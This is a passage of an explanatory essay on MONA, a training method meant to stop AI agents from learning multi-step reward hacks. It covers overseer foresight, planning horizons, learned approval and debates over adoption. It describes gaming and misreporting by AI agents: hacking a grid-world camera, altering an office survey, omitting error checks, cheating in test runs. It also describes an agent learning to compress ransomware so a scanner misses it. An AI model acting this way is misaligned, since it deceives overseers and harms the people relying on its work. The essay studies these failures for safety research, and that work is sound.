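An accurate overseer can still mislead an agent by expecting too much of it. Suppose the assistant can order at the list price, which is worth 0.7, or open negotiations with the supplier. Negotiating is worth 1 if the assistant does it well and 0.2 if it does it badly.

| Chance that the assistant negotiates well | True value of opening negotiations | Better choice |
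|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | Order at the list price |
| 62.5% | 0.70 | Either |
| 90% | 0.92 | Negotiate |

A manager who imagines a skilled negotiator gives the opening a 1 in every row, so a beginner learns to start negotiations that it usually handles badly.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in their own experiments, where the approval scores reflected what an ideal agent would go on to achieve. Scores that reflected what the current agent would achieve would be better, but they would have to change throughout training. The manager would need to mark down negotiation one month and praise it the next as the assistant improved, which Uesato and colleagues think may be unnatural for people. The manager can also underestimate the assistant. If the manager imagines finishing the job personally, a request for 3,000 pages of contracts looks pointless, although the assistant could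 read them all in minutes.

### How far the agent should look ahead

Designers can make up for an overseer's poor foresight by letting the agent learn from some of its later rewards. *MONA* describes a compromise called M-step myopia, in which the agent maximises the average of

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ · rᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹ · rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

where t = i + M. The agent gets credit for the immediate rewards rᴵ over the next M steps, and the overseer's approval rᴬ stands in for everything after that. A discount factor of 0.9 would still give a reward ten steps away about 35% of its weight. With M set to 3, that reward has no weight at all.

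The cutoff is less sharp than the formula implies. Each later action gets credit for rewards one step further away than the action before it, so the best action now can depend on later choices that look beyond the current cutoff. The DeepMind team finds the effects hard to predict but thinks they are probably milder than those of ordinary long-range training.

Researchers tested different horizons in the grid world with the blocked camera, adding random noise to perfect approval to imitate an overseer with worse foresight. As the noise increased, agents needed longer horizons to do the task well, but even when the noise was large, at least one horizon let them do it without hacking.

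That encouraging result depends on the task taking fewer steps than the hack. In the grid world, pushing in one box takes less planning than blocking the camera and pushing in two. In an office, altering the survey might take two steps, while arranging a good supply contract might take thirty. A planning horizon long enough to make up for the manager's poor judgement of contracts would then also let the agent alter the survey. The noise was also random, whereas a real overseer tends to repeat the same mistakes, which an agent can learn to exploit during training.

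### An overseer that has to learn

The sweep started with perfect approval scores and degraded them, but a developer would have to build the scores from examples. Heath tried this in the March 2026 reproduction. One simple classifier estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the approval score was the first estimate minus the second. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

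The short training makes this gap hard to interpret. The learned version trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 full episodes at the maximum length of 50 steps, compared with about 20,000 under perfect approval. Heath took the perfect-approval figure from the DeepMind team's released data and ran only the learned version locally, mostly with a single run per setting. The learned agent's average return was −0.36, and it had apparently learned very little, since an agent that wanders until time runs out gets −0.5.

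Some of the drop may come from the classifiers, which learned from only 512 examples, and some from the lack of training, so it doesn't measure the cost of an imperfect overseer. Running perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps would help separate the two. Longer training with learned approval could reveal a capable agent or bring back the hack, but Heath's longest runs, at 3,072 steps, were far too short to tell.

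### When outcomes are the worse guide

These losses in capability are relative to training on true outcomes, but developers can train only on the outcomes they record. In REALab, the decoupled policy-gradient agent's true return was about 7% lower than that of the agent with protected rewards, but nearly 14 times that of the standard agent, which learned from the reward stored in the blocks. The overseer in this experiment had learned from the protected rewards, so a human overseer would probably have done worse.

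The example of the 100 orders gives a rough break-even point. Suppose that in some cases one of the 100 is a hack, which gets the highest recorded outcome but is worth no more than an average order. Outcome training picks the hack whenever there is one. If the manager sees nothing special in the hack, the manager's judgement gives better results once hacks appear in more than half of cases. If the hack does harm worth 10 standard deviations, the break-even point falls to about a tenth of cases. But if the hack also fools the manager, judging before the results are known gains nothing.

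A developer might not notice the benefit. A MONA agent will usually score worse than an ordinary one on the measure used for training, because only the ordinary agent is trying to maximise that measure. In *MONA*'s programming task, it took a separate set of good tests to show that the MONA agents wrote better code. Shah has described a messier case, in which an ordinary coding agent learns to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. The programs fail months later, and the developers blame bad luck. They would discover a MONA agent's advantage only by noticing that its code caused fewer failures.

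### Work that a program can check

The method barely reduces an agent's capability when an overseer can judge a piece of work completely before anyone uses it. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest example. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that uses fixed rules to confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. If an agent submits a whole proof as one action, the checker can score it immediately, without predicting anything. Nobody has to label the steps, and the score doesn't depend on what happens afterward. A step that looks absurd to every mathematician gets full credit if the proof works, so the agent can learn the equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37.

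The method again reduces capability if the agent submits one lemma at a time and a person has to guess which lemmas will be useful. The checker also confirms only the formal statement, which may not match what its author intended, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the checker. Within those limits, an agent could be trained on hypothetical actions alone and lose almost no capability.

In most jobs, no program can check the quality of an action in advance. The quality of a purchasing order, for example, depends on what the supplier does next. One commenter on the *MONA* blog post expects the method to do as well as the best ordinary training where good ideas are obvious once proposed. It might do worse where ideas are hard to evaluate, even if they are harder still to come up with. Where evaluating an idea is harder than coming up with it, the agent's suggestions don't help the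 overseer.

### Would anyone use it?

The DeepMind team does not recommend MONA for today's systems. It argues that current agents can do only limited damage, and that developers should first improve their monitoring and fix the hacks they find. It makes an exception when a developer considers even rare, disguised violations of a safety property unacceptable and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

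The paper illustrates this with an agent that is trained to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner that checks outgoing code catches the ransomware. If developers then penalise the agent whenever the scanner flags its code, ordinary training may teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, since compressing the code doesn't make an email look more useful to the overseer. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

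One reader of the blog post asked why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it works. Shah replied in early 2025 that no AI company is efficient enough to have found every improvement, and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent. Gray Swan's measurements from November 2026, in which one Gemini 4 model cheated in 18.6% of runs, weaken the second reason. But they don't show how much of the cheating took several steps, and MONA prevents only multi-step cheating.

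In February 2025, Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, challenged Shah on whether companies would have reason to adopt myopic training. Companies would adopt it without encouragement from safety researchers if it made models more useful, he argued, but if it made them less useful, they would need strong evidence of a danger that it removes. Roger doubted that such evidence would appear. He guessed that the most important AI systems, those that will speed up safety research, won't have long-term reward hacks that nobody can see. He would rather accept the same loss of performance for other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible.

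Shah answered that MONA had been about as easy to run as ordinary reinforcement learning, but that nobody yet knew how much it would reduce performance. He thought the biggest open question was how to provide approval that makes a model perform well, and he believed no one had tried to answer it. He expected a company that waited until it needed the method to do badly at first, and thought practising earlier would help. He and Roger eventually agreed that the research could be useful if developers kept fixing individual failures without realising that long-term optimisation was behind many of them. A realistic demonstration of MONA might then persuade them to deal with the common cause. Roger said he would change his advice if the performance loss turned out to be tiny, or if there were decent evidence of hidden long-term hacks with catastrophic consequences.

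Since then, training on outcomes has become a stronger competitor. Pu and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld without example solutions or scores for individual steps. It completed 86.9% of the tasks in the standard test, more than 50 percentage points above its result before training. They avoid scoring individual steps because such scores are imperfect measures of success and can mislead an agent, an objection that also applies to a fallible overseer's approval. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) relies even more on results, using hindsight to help decide which actions in a long task deserve credit. AppWorld suits outcome training, though, because its tests directly check the final state of a simulated world, which is much harder to fake than the results of an office survey.

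Measuring the loss in capability fairly would require ordinary tasks with trustworthy outcomes, which *MONA*'s environments don't provide because the team built them to make ordinary training go wrong. Another commenter on the blog post proposed comparing MONA with an AI overseer that chooses the actions itself, which would help show whether the agent adds anything to its overseer. The trained agent might copy the overseer's choices, make impressive but useless ones, or find good ones that the overseer would have missed. Only the last would justify training it. Shah said that the team had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. He expected this to have become easier, but most of the team had moved on to other work.
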